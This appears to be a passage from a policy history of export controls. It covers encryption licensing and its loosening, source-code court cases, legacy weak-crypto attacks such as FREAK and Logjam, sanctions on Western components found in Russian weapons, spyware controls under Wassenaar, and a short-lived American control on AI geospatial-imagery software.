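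The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA)'s *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on 14 January. Under a licence exception called ENC, companies could export encryption of any key length to any non-government customer once BXA had reviewed the product. They could ship if BXA did not object within 30 days of receiving a complete request. They could also export "retail" products to governments. Other sales to governments still needed a licence, and exports to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria remained banned.

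The new dividing line was therefore the customer, though not a clean one. Banks, hospitals, universities and telephone companies did not count as governments under the rule, but Diffie and Landau call partly state-owned telephone companies a continuing source of friction. High-end network equipment could not qualify as retail, which made sense for an intelligence agency whose main target was national communications systems.

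That June, the EU ended its internal encryption controls and its controls on encryption exports to several close trading partners. According to Ruohonen and Kimppa, this effectively ended the old policy. The United States followed in July so that its exporters would not fall behind. In October 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's second rule titled *Revisions to Encryption Items* removed the 30-day wait and the distinction between governments and other customers for EU countries and eight others.

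Diffie and Landau name several reasons for the retreat, including the demand that the internet created and the spread of open-source software. They also cite government purchasing. The military wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but companies would not put strong encryption in it while the export rules penalised them for doing so.

### Rules for encryption inside other products

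Under the 2000 rule, an encryption chip or module kept its own export control status when built into other equipment, unlike a bearing in a machine. Regulators then had to write exceptions to keep the controls from covering most of the world's software.

Regulators also had to deal with products that contained no encryption but had a place to put it. If an American company exported an email program with a socket for an encryption module, it shipped no cryptography, but a customer in Helsinki could plug in a strong cipher. Regulators called such a socket an open cryptographic interface, defined as a mechanism that lets a customer or other party insert cryptography without the manufacturer's help. Products with one could not use licence exception ENC, except for exports to an American company's own subsidiaries. The definition excluded interfaces limited to a fixed set of algorithms and key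 lengths, and general-purpose interfaces that would accept any sort of add-on.

A manufacturer could keep a socket and avoid the restriction by making the product accept only modules that the manufacturer had digitally signed, as Microsoft did with Windows. The signature requirement gave an identifiable company the power to refuse a module, so the rule in effect led software makers to build a control point into their own products. The rule couldn't do this for open-source software, because it exempted publicly available source code and anyone with the source code can add a socket. A version of the Lisbon contract reader that let customers plug in any language model would have the same kind of socket.

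The mass-market note dealt with products sold too widely for anyone to check the buyers. It covered products available to the public without restriction through shops, mail order, telephone or online sales, if users could not easily change the encryption and could install the product without much help from the supplier. At first it covered only keys of up to 64 bits. In 2002 BIS extended it to products with longer keys, subject to a 30-day review of each product. Once BIS had released a product, the ordinary de minimis and publication rules could apply to it again.

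Both tests covered distribution and tampering, not the harm a product could do. A retail program with 128-bit encryption protected a criminal's messages as well as anyone else's. Regulators accepted this because they had no practical way to stop a product on general sale in computer shops.

The exclusion based on a product's primary function came last. Wassenaar members agreed on it in December 2009, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) put it into American law. It exempts a product from the encryption controls if the product's main purpose is something other than computing, communications, networking or information security, and if the encryption only supports that purpose. This covers a refrigerator that encrypts its maintenance reports and a video game that uses encryption to prevent copying, but not a router. The principal-element rule considers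 how important the part is within the product, whereas this exclusion starts from what the whole product is for. Manufacturers can usually determine that more easily, though a product with many functions can leave room for argument.

### From licensing sales to reports by the maker

Under munitions licensing, an official had to approve each sale in advance. Under the 2000 rule, BXA reviewed each product once, and the exporter then reported sales twice a year. For sales through distributors and resellers, the exporter reported their names and the quantities shipped, and included the final customer's details only if it already collected them. It did not have to report free or anonymous downloads, or retail sales to individual consumers.

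An American company that sold encryption chips, toolkits or commercial source code to a foreign manufacturer had to report the manufacturer's name and address, with a technical description of the product they went into. The foreign product stayed under the EAR but needed no review of its own. The government thus used component suppliers to identify integrators without having to approve their products.

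Exporters of published source code only had to email BXA its internet address or a copy of the code. They still could not knowingly send it to an embargoed country. But under the rule, posting it where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly making a forbidden export, so a programmer did not have to worry about who did.

In 2010 BIS moved from approving products to approving companies, an arrangement it compared to a bulk licence. For less sensitive products, a company registered once, received a number, and could export immediately. Each February it sent BIS a list of the encryption products it had classified itself and exported the previous year. Other exporters could rely on the maker's classification and file nothing. BIS kept the 30-day review for more sensitive products, such as code-breaking tools and some network-forensics software. It also relaxed controls on most encryption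 technology, except technology for open cryptographic interfaces, and expected this to cut licence applications for encryption technology by about 60%.

BIS dropped the separate registration in 2016. In March 2021 it ended the annual report for most finished mass-market products and the email notice for most published source code. It also let makers of mass-market encryption chips, libraries and toolkits classify their own products and report yearly instead of needing a review. After thirty years of loosening, much of the remaining routine paperwork for mass-market encryption fell on component suppliers.

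The reports also went to an office at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. An intelligence agency can use a list of who makes which encryption products even if it cannot block any of those products. Diffie and Landau saw little value in the notices for open-source code, since the agencies presumably watched the web anyway.

### Source code as speech

While officials were loosening the export rules, two professors challenged them in court. One, Daniel Bernstein, had written a short program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley. The rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short, fixed-length code that nobody can feasibly reverse. Snuffle made an encryption system out of any such function. Bernstein thought the distinction was absurd and wrote Snuffle partly to prove it. The State Department told him he would need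 a munitions licence to publish it.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations, so the licensing scheme restrained speech before publication. The court rejected the scheme because officials could refuse a licence on vague national-security grounds, applications that reached the president had no time limit, and applicants could not go to court. Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought that source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine and that most people who download it have no interest in any ideas it contains.

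The majority called its holding narrow. It did not decide whether compiled object code is speech, and it said that much software surely is not. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999), but the rehearing never happened because the government changed the rules first.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. Officials said he could export a printed textbook chapter containing the code, but might need a licence to export the same chapter in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that the First Amendment protects source code as a way of exchanging ideas about programming. It added that national security can outweigh that protection, and that a court should consider what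 the code does when weighing the government's interest. It did not decide which side won on that test, and sent the case back to the lower court to reconsider under the new export rules.

Of the two appeals rulings, only *Junger* stood, and it did not strike down any export control. Still, the prospect of a Supreme Court defeat gave the government a reason to exempt published source code. The rulings would be less useful against controls on model weights, because people cannot read weights as they read source code.

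### FREAK and Logjam

The weak export options stayed in web software long after anyone needed them. In March 2015 researchers at the French institute INRIA, Microsoft and elsewhere announced an attack called FREAK. The export rules had limited browsers and servers to 512-bit public keys for agreeing on a secret at the start of a connection. (Public keys have to be much longer than the keys that scramble the messages to give similar protection.) An attacker between a browser and a server could alter the browser's opening request to ask for the export option. A server that still supported the option would reply with a 512-bit key, and a bug made many browsers accept it. The attacker could then break the key in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing. Many servers reused the same export key until someone restarted them, so one break could expose many connections.

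University of Michigan researchers scanned the web and found that 36.7% of servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade keys, as did 26.3% of all servers offering secure connections and 9.6% of the million most popular domains. The NSA's public website was among those affected. The share among servers with browser-trusted certificates later fell to 6.5% as operators switched the option off.

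Logjam, announced that May, used a similar trick against a different way of agreeing on a secret. The flaw was in the protocol, so the attack did not require a browser bug. Of the million most popular domains, 8.4% were vulnerable. Most of the work in breaking a connection depends only on a large prime number that the server uses, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After about a week of computing for that prime, the researchers could break each connection in about a minute.

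These figures count exploitable servers, not actual attacks. They also reflect careless maintenance, because operators could have disabled the options at any time after 2000. But the options existed only because of the export rules, and fifteen years later they still put Americans and everyone else at risk.

### Did the controls fail, or buy time?

Schneier (1999), in *International Cryptography*, argued that export controls on encryption had failed. Officials had said there were no foreign encryption products, and several studies then found hundreds. Officials next said the foreign products were inferior. Schneier, a cryptographer, called this nonsense, because the field was international and most of its conferences took place outside the United States. Pyetranker (2015), in *An Umbrella in a Hurricane*, concluded more broadly from history that products of this kind are generally unsuited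 to export control. PGP is good evidence for this view, because by the early 1990s anyone abroad who wanted strong encryption badly enough could get it.

Diffie and Landau disliked the controls as much as Schneier did, yet they judged the policy a success for forty of its fifty years because they had a different aim in mind. The controls could not keep encryption from a determined government, but they could keep it out of ordinary products, so that most of the world's messages travelled unprotected and the NSA could sort through them. The weak editions of Netscape and Notes are examples of this effect.

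It is harder to say how long the controls delayed the spread of encryption. For most of those forty years few civilians wanted it, so there was little to delay. Diffie and Landau also say that use stayed low because encryption was difficult to build into communication systems and brings little benefit until nearly everyone has it. The controls' effect is clearest in the 1990s, when customers wanted strong encryption and American companies sold them weaker products. That suggests a delay of several years, although we can't know what would have happened without the controls.

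Export controls delayed the spread of strong encryption because a few American companies made most of the software and had to wait for permission to export it. The delay ended when programmers around the world could write and share strong encryption themselves. A competent programmer can write a strong cipher from a published description in days, while training a frontier AI model takes far more money and computing power, so foreign substitutes should be slower to appear. That advantage lasts only while the model's weights stay private, because once someone posts them, copying the model is no harder than copying PGP was.

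## Ordinary parts inside weapons, 1990–2026

Controls on satellites and encryption started from items that officials had described on a list, but many parts inside modern weapons are too ordinary to control that way. The British and EU lists, for example, control a microprocessor mainly if its maker rates it to work above 125 °C or below −55 °C. A small attack drone can fly on chips that are also used in washing machines, so any technical threshold that covered the drone's chips would cover the washing machines' chips too. Governments therefore tried to control ordinary parts by who receives them and for what purpose.

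### Iraq and the first catch-all rules

After the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors found that Iraq had been running a large secret nuclear-weapons programme. Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors had been visiting its declared sites for years. Exporting countries' common list of controlled nuclear goods covered reactors, enrichment plants and parts specially designed for them. Iraq instead bought general-purpose machine tools, vacuum equipment and high-strength metals, and set out to make the listed items itself.

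The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had not met since the late 1970s, reconvened in March 1991. Its members met in Warsaw the next year and adopted a second list, of more than sixty dual-use items. They agreed to refuse a sale if the buyer would use the item for a nuclear explosive or in a nuclear plant closed to inspectors, or if the risk of diversion was unacceptable. The new list covered much of what Iraq had bought, but it still left out items just below its thresholds.

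Catch-all controls were meant to cover items that were not on the control lists. The United States already required a licence for any item, listed or not, that the exporter knew would go into a nuclear weapon. In December 1990 President George H. W. Bush announced that similar rules would apply to missiles and to chemical and biological weapons. The EU put a catch-all into its first common dual-use regulation in 1994. The Australia Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group added catch-alls to their guidelines between 2002 and 2004.

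A failed British prosecution over exports to Iraq showed how hard it can be to prove deception about end use. Officials had licensed exports of machine tools that Iraq used to make munitions. The government then prosecuted three executives of the manufacturer, Matrix Churchill, for misleading officials about the machines' purpose. The trial collapsed in November 1992 after Alan Clark, a former trade minister, conceded in court that he had known the machines were not just for civilian engineering. The company's managing director had also been passing information about Iraq to British intelligence.

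### What an exporter has to know

Under American law, a catch-all control can take effect in two ways. BIS can tell a company that a certain sale or customer needs a licence, in what exporters call an is-informed letter, and the requirement then applies whatever the company believes. Without such a letter, the requirement applies only if the exporter knows of the forbidden use, which includes being aware that it is highly probable.

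Under BIS's guidance, a seller may accept a customer's statement about end use unless something about the order is suspicious, such as goods that don't fit the buyer's line of business or a buyer who declines the installation and training that normally come with the product. The seller must then ask for an explanation and, if it doesn't get a satisfactory one, hold the shipment or go to BIS. What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge.

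EU law has a similar structure with an extra step. An exporter needs a licence if its government has told it of a forbidden end use. If the exporter is aware of one without being told, it must notify the government, which decides whether to require a licence. Each member state may also extend the duty to exporters who have grounds for suspicion.

The size of an order can suggest that a part is meant for a weapon. In 2003 Asher Karni, a businessman in South Africa, tried to buy 200 triggered spark gaps from an American manufacturer. These electrical switches can help detonate a nuclear weapon. Hospitals also use them in machines that break up kidney stones, but a hospital needs only a handful. After an anonymous tip, American agents had the manufacturer disable the first batch and tracked it to Pakistan. Karni pleaded guilty and received a three-year sentence.

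Spark gaps are expensive, specialised and on the nuclear dual-use list. The same procedure is much less effective for a chip that costs a dollar or two. Its maker sells it by the million, partly through distributors who resell it to thousands of firms, and has no particular reason to ask what any one reel is for. If the maker honestly does not know where the chips end up, it has usually broken no catch-all rule.

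### Western parts in Russian weapons

In August 2022 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a study of 27 Russian weapons and military systems that Ukrainian forces had recovered. The BBC's *Tighter export controls on electronics could hamper Russia's war effort* reported that the researchers found at least 450 different kinds of foreign-made component. American companies made about two-thirds of the components, and two of those companies, Analog Devices and Texas Instruments, made nearly a quarter of the Western ones, according to HeraldLIVE's *Russian weapons in Ukraine are powered by hundreds of Western parts* (2022).

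Export controls covered only about 80 of the 450 kinds of part, according to *Western parts found in Russian weapons in Ukraine*. RUSI's *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts, report says* (2022) notes that many of the others also go into household goods such as microwaves. More than four-fifths of the kinds could therefore have passed a check against the control lists.

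RUSI's *矽生命線* (2022), the Chinese edition of the study, reports that researchers inspected a large sample of the weapons in person and compared the parts with manufacturers' published descriptions and serial numbers. Because grey and black markets sell counterfeit chips, the researchers could not be certain that every part was genuine, but they assumed that most were. They drew some confidence from internal Russian government assessments that stressed a heavy dependence on certain foreign manufacturers. The study established this dependence but could not test the 2022 controls, because it mostly measured what Russia had bought before the invasion, including a Texas Instruments chip in a missile that was dated 1988.

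Ukraine has continued the work on a larger scale. Its military intelligence agency publishes a database, War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*, which held 6,107 components from 208 weapons on 30 September 2026. Each entry gives the part's markings and, where known, its maker, the country of the maker's headquarters and the production date. The database lists 114 parts for the RM-48U strike missile. The agency could not identify the makers of some of them, and one is an Analog Devices chip made in June 2022, four months after the invasion. Prosecutors keep a separate catalogue of more than 16,000 components from over 30 countries, according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026).

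The parts' countries of origin have changed unevenly across weapons. In January 2024, *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock et al., 2024) counted 2,797 recovered parts, 72% of them from American companies and 4% from Chinese ones. *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Chinese parts made up 65% of the foreign electronics in the Geran-2, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed drone. But American companies made 76 of the 98 foreign parts in one of the newer, jet-powered Geran-4 drones and 81 of 115 in a Geran-5. They also made 52 of 93 in a new mini cruise missile, according to *Russia’s new mini cruise missile is packed with American technology* (Mukhina, 2026).

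Production dates are the best evidence that parts still get past export controls. For *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (2026), Yurchenko obtained a Ukrainian intelligence report on a Geran-4 drone that fell near Kyiv on 12 August 2026. Of the twelve date codes in the report, seven were from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024. The latest, March 2026, was on timing chips with markings like those of the American firm CTS. If the markings are genuine, the drone fell about five months after the chips were made. The drone also contained a diode made in February 2026 by Vishay, an American company that says it stopped all shipments to Russia in 2022.

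These counts treat a cheap diode and a navigation module alike, so an American share of 70% means 70% of the parts listed, and the American share of cost or importance may be very different. A part counts as American if its maker has its headquarters in the United States, even if a factory in Malaysia assembled it. Investigators see only the weapons that fall where they can reach them, and Ukraine, which wants tighter sanctions, chooses which findings to publish. Investigators cannot tell from a date code who sold the part or whether the maker could have known where it was going.

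### The Common High Priority List

Most of these parts were outside the technical lists, so the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan drew up a different sort of list for Russia. The Common High Priority List identifies goods by their six-digit codes in the Harmonized System, which customs services around the world use to classify trade. It had 45 codes in September 2023 and now has 50, in six tiers:

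- Tier 1 is integrated circuits, which Russia needs for precision weapons and cannot make in sufficient quality.
- Tier 2 is other electronics, such as wireless and satellite-navigation equipment.
- Tier 3.A is more widely available electronics, and Tier 3.B is mechanical and optical parts such as bearings.
- Tier 4.A is equipment for making and testing electronics, and Tier 4.B is computer-controlled machine tools.

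Customs officers and bank clerks can read a tariff code on an invoice without knowing a chip's temperature rating, but the codes are broad. The list includes smartphones, for example, which Bilousova and colleagues left out of their own set of critical goods because most buyers are civilians.

For direct sales to Russia, this largely removed the need to prove knowledge, because coalition exporters could no longer send the listed goods there without permission, whoever the customer was. The coalition consists of the countries that imposed controls, including EU members, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. For sales to other countries, whether a seller broke the law still depended mostly on what it knew about resale. Since March 2024 the EU has required exporters of listed goods to put a ban on re-export to Russia into their contracts with buyers in most non-allied countries.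 Exporters can sue buyers who break the ban, but the contract doesn't let them see what buyers do with the goods.

Banks were a useful control point because payments had to pass through them even when the goods never touched coalition territory. In December 2023 the United States authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) reports that monthly Tier 3.A exports from India to Russia rose from $1–10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September. The US Treasury had reportedly sent a warning to the Indian banks' association in July. Risinger and colleagues attribute part of this to Russian and Indian efforts to balance their trade, but a 95% fall in a month is hard to explain without the warning.

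### What the trade figures show

Bilousova and colleagues, several of them at the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE), used records of individual Russian import transactions. Russia's imports of goods now on the priority list averaged $1.04 billion a month from January 2021 to February 2022, then fell 45.5% to $565 million a month from March to July 2022. They returned to $1.04 billion a month for the rest of the year and averaged $932 million in the first ten months of 2023, 10% below the level before the invasion. Imports under a broader set of 485 codes that the researchers chose recovered less and were still down 28.8%.

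The comparison depends on the starting period, because Russia stocked up before the invasion, importing $1.59 billion a month in the last quarter of 2021. Without that quarter, the earlier average is about $0.89 billion a month, slightly less than the $932 million in 2023. However, Russia was probably paying more for each item by then. If prices had risen by 40%, for example, the $932 million would have bought about a third fewer goods than the original average did, while Russia's arms factories needed many more.

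The study also traced who was involved at each stage of the supply chain:

| Stage, January–October 2023 | Coalition | Mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of the producer | 43.9% | 41.0% |
| Place of manufacture | 20.9% | 63.1% |
| Final seller to Russia | 9.7% | 38.0% |
| Place of final shipment | 4.8% | 53.2% |

Hong Kong firms made another 30.9% of the final sales. Coalition governments had less chance to see a product the further it had moved along the supply chain. On the last leg to Russia, their customs officers could inspect less than 5% of these goods by value, although companies from coalition countries had designed or branded nearly half.

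Complete transaction records became harder to obtain after 2023, so KSE's later work relied on export figures published by Russia's trading partners. Using these figures, Risinger and colleagues reported in April 2026 that imports had fallen by more than half for an extended period and that China now supplied about 75%, but they warned that the method undercounts. In October, KSE's *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (2026) compared the published figures with the available transaction records and found large gaps. Hong Kong's official exports of listed goods to Russia had more than halved since the invasion, but its real exports may have doubled. Russia's total imports may have matched or exceeded the pre-war level in 2023 before falling in 2024.

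Microelectronics was the tier that the coalition most wanted to stop, and the only one where estimated imports stayed consistently above pre-war levels. Chips are small, valuable for their weight and useful to almost any electronics firm. Official statistics suggested that the controls were markedly successful, but the transaction records do not support this, at least for the first two years.

### Cost and delay

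Supporters of the controls reply that even leaky controls make Russia pay more and wait longer. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock 2026), the July edition of the same series, compares the average price Russia pays for goods under a given code with the price other buyers pay. By 2025 Russia was paying China a premium of about 300%, or four times what China's other customers paid. Across all suppliers, Russia's premium over world prices was below 50% for most of the war, and for Tier 2 goods Russia paid less than other buyers.

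Risinger and Hilgenstock caution that the results depend heavily on method. A tariff code covers products of very different quality, so Russia may be paying more partly because it buys better ones. Russia already paid China a premium in 2021. Risinger and Hilgenstock also saw no immediate jump after the American threat to banks in December 2023.

Even a large premium on a cheap part adds little to the cost of a weapon. To use invented figures, if the 98 foreign parts in a $50,000 drone normally cost $10 each, quadrupling their price adds $2,940, or 6%, to the cost of the drone. Quadrupling the price of a $300,000 machine tool adds $900,000. Russia has paid Chinese suppliers a premium of close to 300% for machine tools, yet that is the only tier in which it has increased its imports, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock. This tier also contains coalition technology. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukrainian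 intelligence says Russia’s missile makers use gear from seven countries*, reports that 17 of 30 foreign-made items at Russian arms plants came from outside China, and that Chinese machines there contained European, Japanese and Taiwanese parts.

The delay was clearest at the start. For five months in 2022 Russia could import only about half its usual amount, and KSE Institute's *Russian import of critical components* (2024) concluded that the controls had reduced its ability to make armoured vehicles, artillery and missiles. Missile production still grew, from about 50 a month in 2022 to 115 by the end of 2023, according to Ukrainian government estimates cited by Bilousova and colleagues. It might have grown faster without the controls, but nobody has a good way to measure by how much. The CTS chips' five-month journey suggests that by 2026 at least some supply lines were nearly as fast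 as commercial ones.

Substitution makes the balance harder to judge, because each Western part that Russia replaces with a Chinese one hurts Russia now but weakens the coalition's influence later, as happened when European satellite makers designed out American parts. Deryugina and Shepotylo (2026), in *China's Support for Russia*, think pressure should now focus on China. They propose that the EU, which bought about $560 billion of Chinese goods in 2025, offer China better market access if it verifiably ends military-related supplies to Russia, and penalize it if it does not. That would be a trade negotiation, and its outcome would depend on China, which never joined the controls.

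Bilousova and colleagues focused instead on the manufacturer's first sale to a distributor, because each resale makes a chip harder to follow. They argued that manufacturers would check their distributors properly only if governments investigated the manufacturers and imposed meaningful fines. According to BlackSeaNews' *ГУР ідентифікувало вже понад 5,8 тисячі іноземних компонентів* (2026), Ukraine has given partner governments hundreds of serial numbers from recovered weapons. Manufacturers could match these numbers to their sales records.

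American enforcement, by contrast, has been light. YAC News, citing a law firm's count, reports that BIS imposed six corporate penalties over exports to Russia between January 2025 and November 2026, worth $5.6 million in total. In the same period it fined one company, the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials, $252 million over exports to China. The poor results of the past two years therefore reflect both light enforcement and the difficulty of enforcing the control, and the trade data cannot separate the two effects.

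## Software controlled by what it does, 2013–2025

Officials can tell programs apart by what they do, although they could not tell the ordinary chips in a drone from those in a washing machine. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 member states, wrote a control on spyware based on what the software does.

### What counts as intrusion software

After the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011, researchers and campaigners found that Western companies had sold surveillance tools to governments that used them against dissidents. *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (Korzak, 2025) names Gamma International, Amesys and Hacking Team among the sellers. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) reports that the British and French governments then negotiated two additions to Wassenaar's dual-use list. One covered systems for monitoring internet traffic,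 which few people objected to, and the other concerned "intrusion software".

The definition has two parts. The program must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus software, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also do at least one of these things:

- extract data from the device, or alter system or user data;
- change the normal path of a running program so that it carries out instructions from outside.

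Notes to the definition exclude debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy protection and software that owners install to track lost equipment. The definition does not refer to spying or consent, so it can cover a program that tests a bank's defences as well as one that reads a journalist's messages.

Commercial spyware usually consists of an implant that runs on the target's phone and a console that the customer uses to build implants, deliver them and collect the data they send back. Wassenaar controlled systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not the implant itself. Companies such as Hacking Team sold the console to police and intelligence agencies, so the control applied to identifiable sellers working under contract. A control on the implant would also have applied to people it wasn't meant for. A dissident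 would have exported a controlled item by crossing a border with an infected phone, as would an antivirus company by sending a captured sample to its laboratory abroad.

The members did, however, control technology for developing intrusion software, meaning the know-how for building the implant, and that clause caused much of the trouble that followed.

### The 2015 proposal and the researchers' objections

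The EU added the new items to its control list fairly quickly, while the United States asked for comments first. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada. BIS said the entries covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weak points by attacking their own networks, and the controlled technology included proprietary research on vulnerabilities. It also denied the new items the mass-market relief that most ordinary encryption software had received.

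BIS said it would look favourably on sales to most American subsidiaries, to commercial partners in friendly countries and to four allied governments. It would refuse by default any product that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit hides an intruder's presence, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A testing toolkit that lets users load their own exploits arguably supports zero-day exploits even if it contains none, much as an email program with an open socket could accept strong encryption without including it.

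The proposal also required applicants to list the intrusion-related functions that came from other companies' modules, name each module's maker and version, and state how the product linked to it. BIS could ask for the relevant source code.

The proposal drew almost 300 comments. Symantec, FireEye and other security companies pointed out that legitimate protective software also "hooks" into other programs and changes how they run, which is close to the second half of the definition. Researchers worried about exchanging exploits, because the usual way to prove a flaw is to send the software's maker a short program that exploits it. Hinck reports that, under BIS's reading, potentially any exploit sent abroad or given to a foreign national would have needed a licence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation said that BIS's published answers to questions added to the confusion. Human-rights and internet-freedom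 groups joined the industry in opposing the proposal, although the control was meant to protect the people they served.

The government dropped the proposal and went back to Wassenaar. Its negotiators failed to get narrower wording in December 2016, and succeeded a year later. The 2017 text made three main changes:

- It replaced the broad wording about operating or communicating with intrusion software with "command and control", which describes the spyware console more closely.
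- It excluded products limited to software updates that the system's owner or administrator has authorised.
- It exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

Vulnerability disclosure means sharing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, so that it can be fixed. The same technical description of an exploit can therefore be exempt when a researcher sends it to the software's maker and controlled when it goes to a broker. The members had based the control on function, but to make it workable they had to make it depend on purpose again.

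### The American rule of 2021 and what it caught

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) adopted the revised controls, which took effect in March 2022. The rule put the items on the control list but exempted most sales through a new licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). ACE does not cover countries under the tightest restrictions. Sales to government buyers in a wider set of countries of concern generally need a licence, as do sales to most private buyers in countries that raise national-security worries or are under American arms embargoes. Banks, insurers, hospitals and American subsidiaries in those countries can still receive most of the items. No one can use ACE if they know, or have reason to know, that the buyer will break into systems without the owner's permission. The exclusion for published material still applies, so a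 researcher may post an exploit publicly but might need a licence to send it privately to a foreign official.

Only 12 people or organisations commented this time. One objected that researchers would have to check whether a foreign colleague worked for a government. BIS agreed that they sometimes would, but kept the requirement. Its final rule, in the Federal Register (2022), also closed a loophole created by combining components. A hacking tool that contains certain encryption functions is controlled under the encryption entries instead, and the older encryption exception did not ban unauthorised break-ins. A seller could have escaped the ban by adding cryptography to the tool, so BIS added the same ban to the encryption exception.

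BIS expected the rule to affect very little trade. In 2020 exporters had made 980 shipments, worth $39.1 million, under the existing entries that the rule amended. Of these, 120, worth $1.9 million, went to countries where ACE would not be available, and would now need licences. BIS had no trade records for the new entries, so it used the value of all American telecoms and computing service exports to estimate that they would require 50 more licences a year. It assumed that each of the 170 applications would take 29.6 minutes, and estimated that the paperwork would cost $2,520 a year. One commenter called that a gross underestimate, and BIS answered that nobody had supplied a better figure.

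Those numbers are forecasts, and they don't measure how many sales a government refused or how many abusive customers went without the software. A low count could mean that American companies sell little spyware, or that ACE exempts nearly everything they do sell. Korzak argues that, a dozen years after Wassenaar adopted the controls, governments need to gather data systematically on applications, approvals and denials before anyone can assess them.

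The spyware trade has continued. In 2021 the Pegasus Project, a media investigation, reported that several EU governments had apparently used spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, and a European Parliament inquiry later found that some of this use broke EU law. EU export controls apply to sales leaving the Union, so they could not stop member states from buying spyware. Israel does not belong to Wassenaar. It generally copies the Wassenaar lists into its own law, but Korzak describes its controls on intrusion software as less stringent than those agreed in 2013. Companies can also move their offices to a country with looser rules. The American government has since turned to sanctions on spyware companies and visa bans for people in the trade, which do not depend on classifying software.

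The words "specially designed" also limit how far these entries cover AI. The entries might well cover a model trained to break into networks, but probably not a general-purpose model that writes working exploits, because it was not specially designed for that purpose. China, which is also outside Wassenaar, has drafted control items aimed at AI cyber tools.

### Emerging technologies under the 2018 law

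In August 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which required the Commerce Department to set appropriate controls on "emerging and foundational technologies". The act did not specify these technologies. It also left the administration to decide what was essential to national security, as *Export Controls* (Bown 2020) points out. Commerce had to consider how far other countries had already developed a technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread abroad.

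That November Commerce asked the public how to identify emerging technologies, and Digital Watch's *The US government is considering controls on exports of emerging technologies* lists AI among the candidates. A broad control would have been difficult because AI was already in commercial use. Bown notes that banks were using it to detect fraud, and Netflix to recommend films. Bown also warns that uncertainty alone could make American companies hold back research and investment.

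The consultation produced no general AI entry. Cremean, writing about six years after the Act, found that the government had been slow to list AI software and had adopted only a few narrow controls. Cremean argues that the agencies declined to impose many software controls because they would have been ineffective. The Act's test supports this reading, since Commerce could hardly show that a licence requirement would limit the spread of software anyone could already download.

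### The geospatial imagery control

The narrowest of these controls took effect on 6 January 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence for certain programs that train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI system suited to recognising images. The training had to serve the automatic analysis of satellite or aerial images and of point clouds, which are three-dimensional maps made of measured points. A program came under control only if it did all four of the following:

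- It gave the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to create examples of what to look for and what to ignore.
- It adjusted the examples of the wanted object to a standard scale, colour and rotation.
- It trained the network on both kinds of example.
- It used the trained network to find the object in new images by matching rotational patterns.

The entry would not have covered a tool that users ran by typing commands instead of through a graphical interface. It also would not have covered a finished detector sold on its own, since that product trains nothing. Because the entry described only one way to build a tool that militaries wanted, a competent engineer could avoid it by using a different design.

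Aitel, who founded the security company Immunity, made a related criticism in *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI*. He wrote that almost any machine-learning project of this kind has an interface, standardises its data and trains on positive and negative examples, so only the rotational matching was distinctive. Unlike a limit on the size of a chip's features, the rule also contained no number for an exporter to measure against. It would not cover the same code used on medical scans. Aitel concluded that the more generally useful a technology is, the less a control on one use of it can achieve.

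BIS had controlled the software only temporarily, in a holding class that lasts one year and can be extended twice, by a year each time, while the United States asks the relevant regime, in this case Wassenaar, to adopt the control. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) explained that the software would fall back to the residual class, EAR99, if Wassenaar did not adopt the control. The United States made its proposal within the first year, but Wassenaar did not formally convene in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021. BIS therefore extended the control a second time, to 6 January 2023, in its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022).

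It appears to have lapsed on that date. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still lists the entry, with 6 January 2023 as the day it becomes EAR99, and a June 2026 copy on CustomsMobile shows no later change. To extend the control again, the under secretary in charge of BIS would have had to declare the extension in the national interest and publish the decision.

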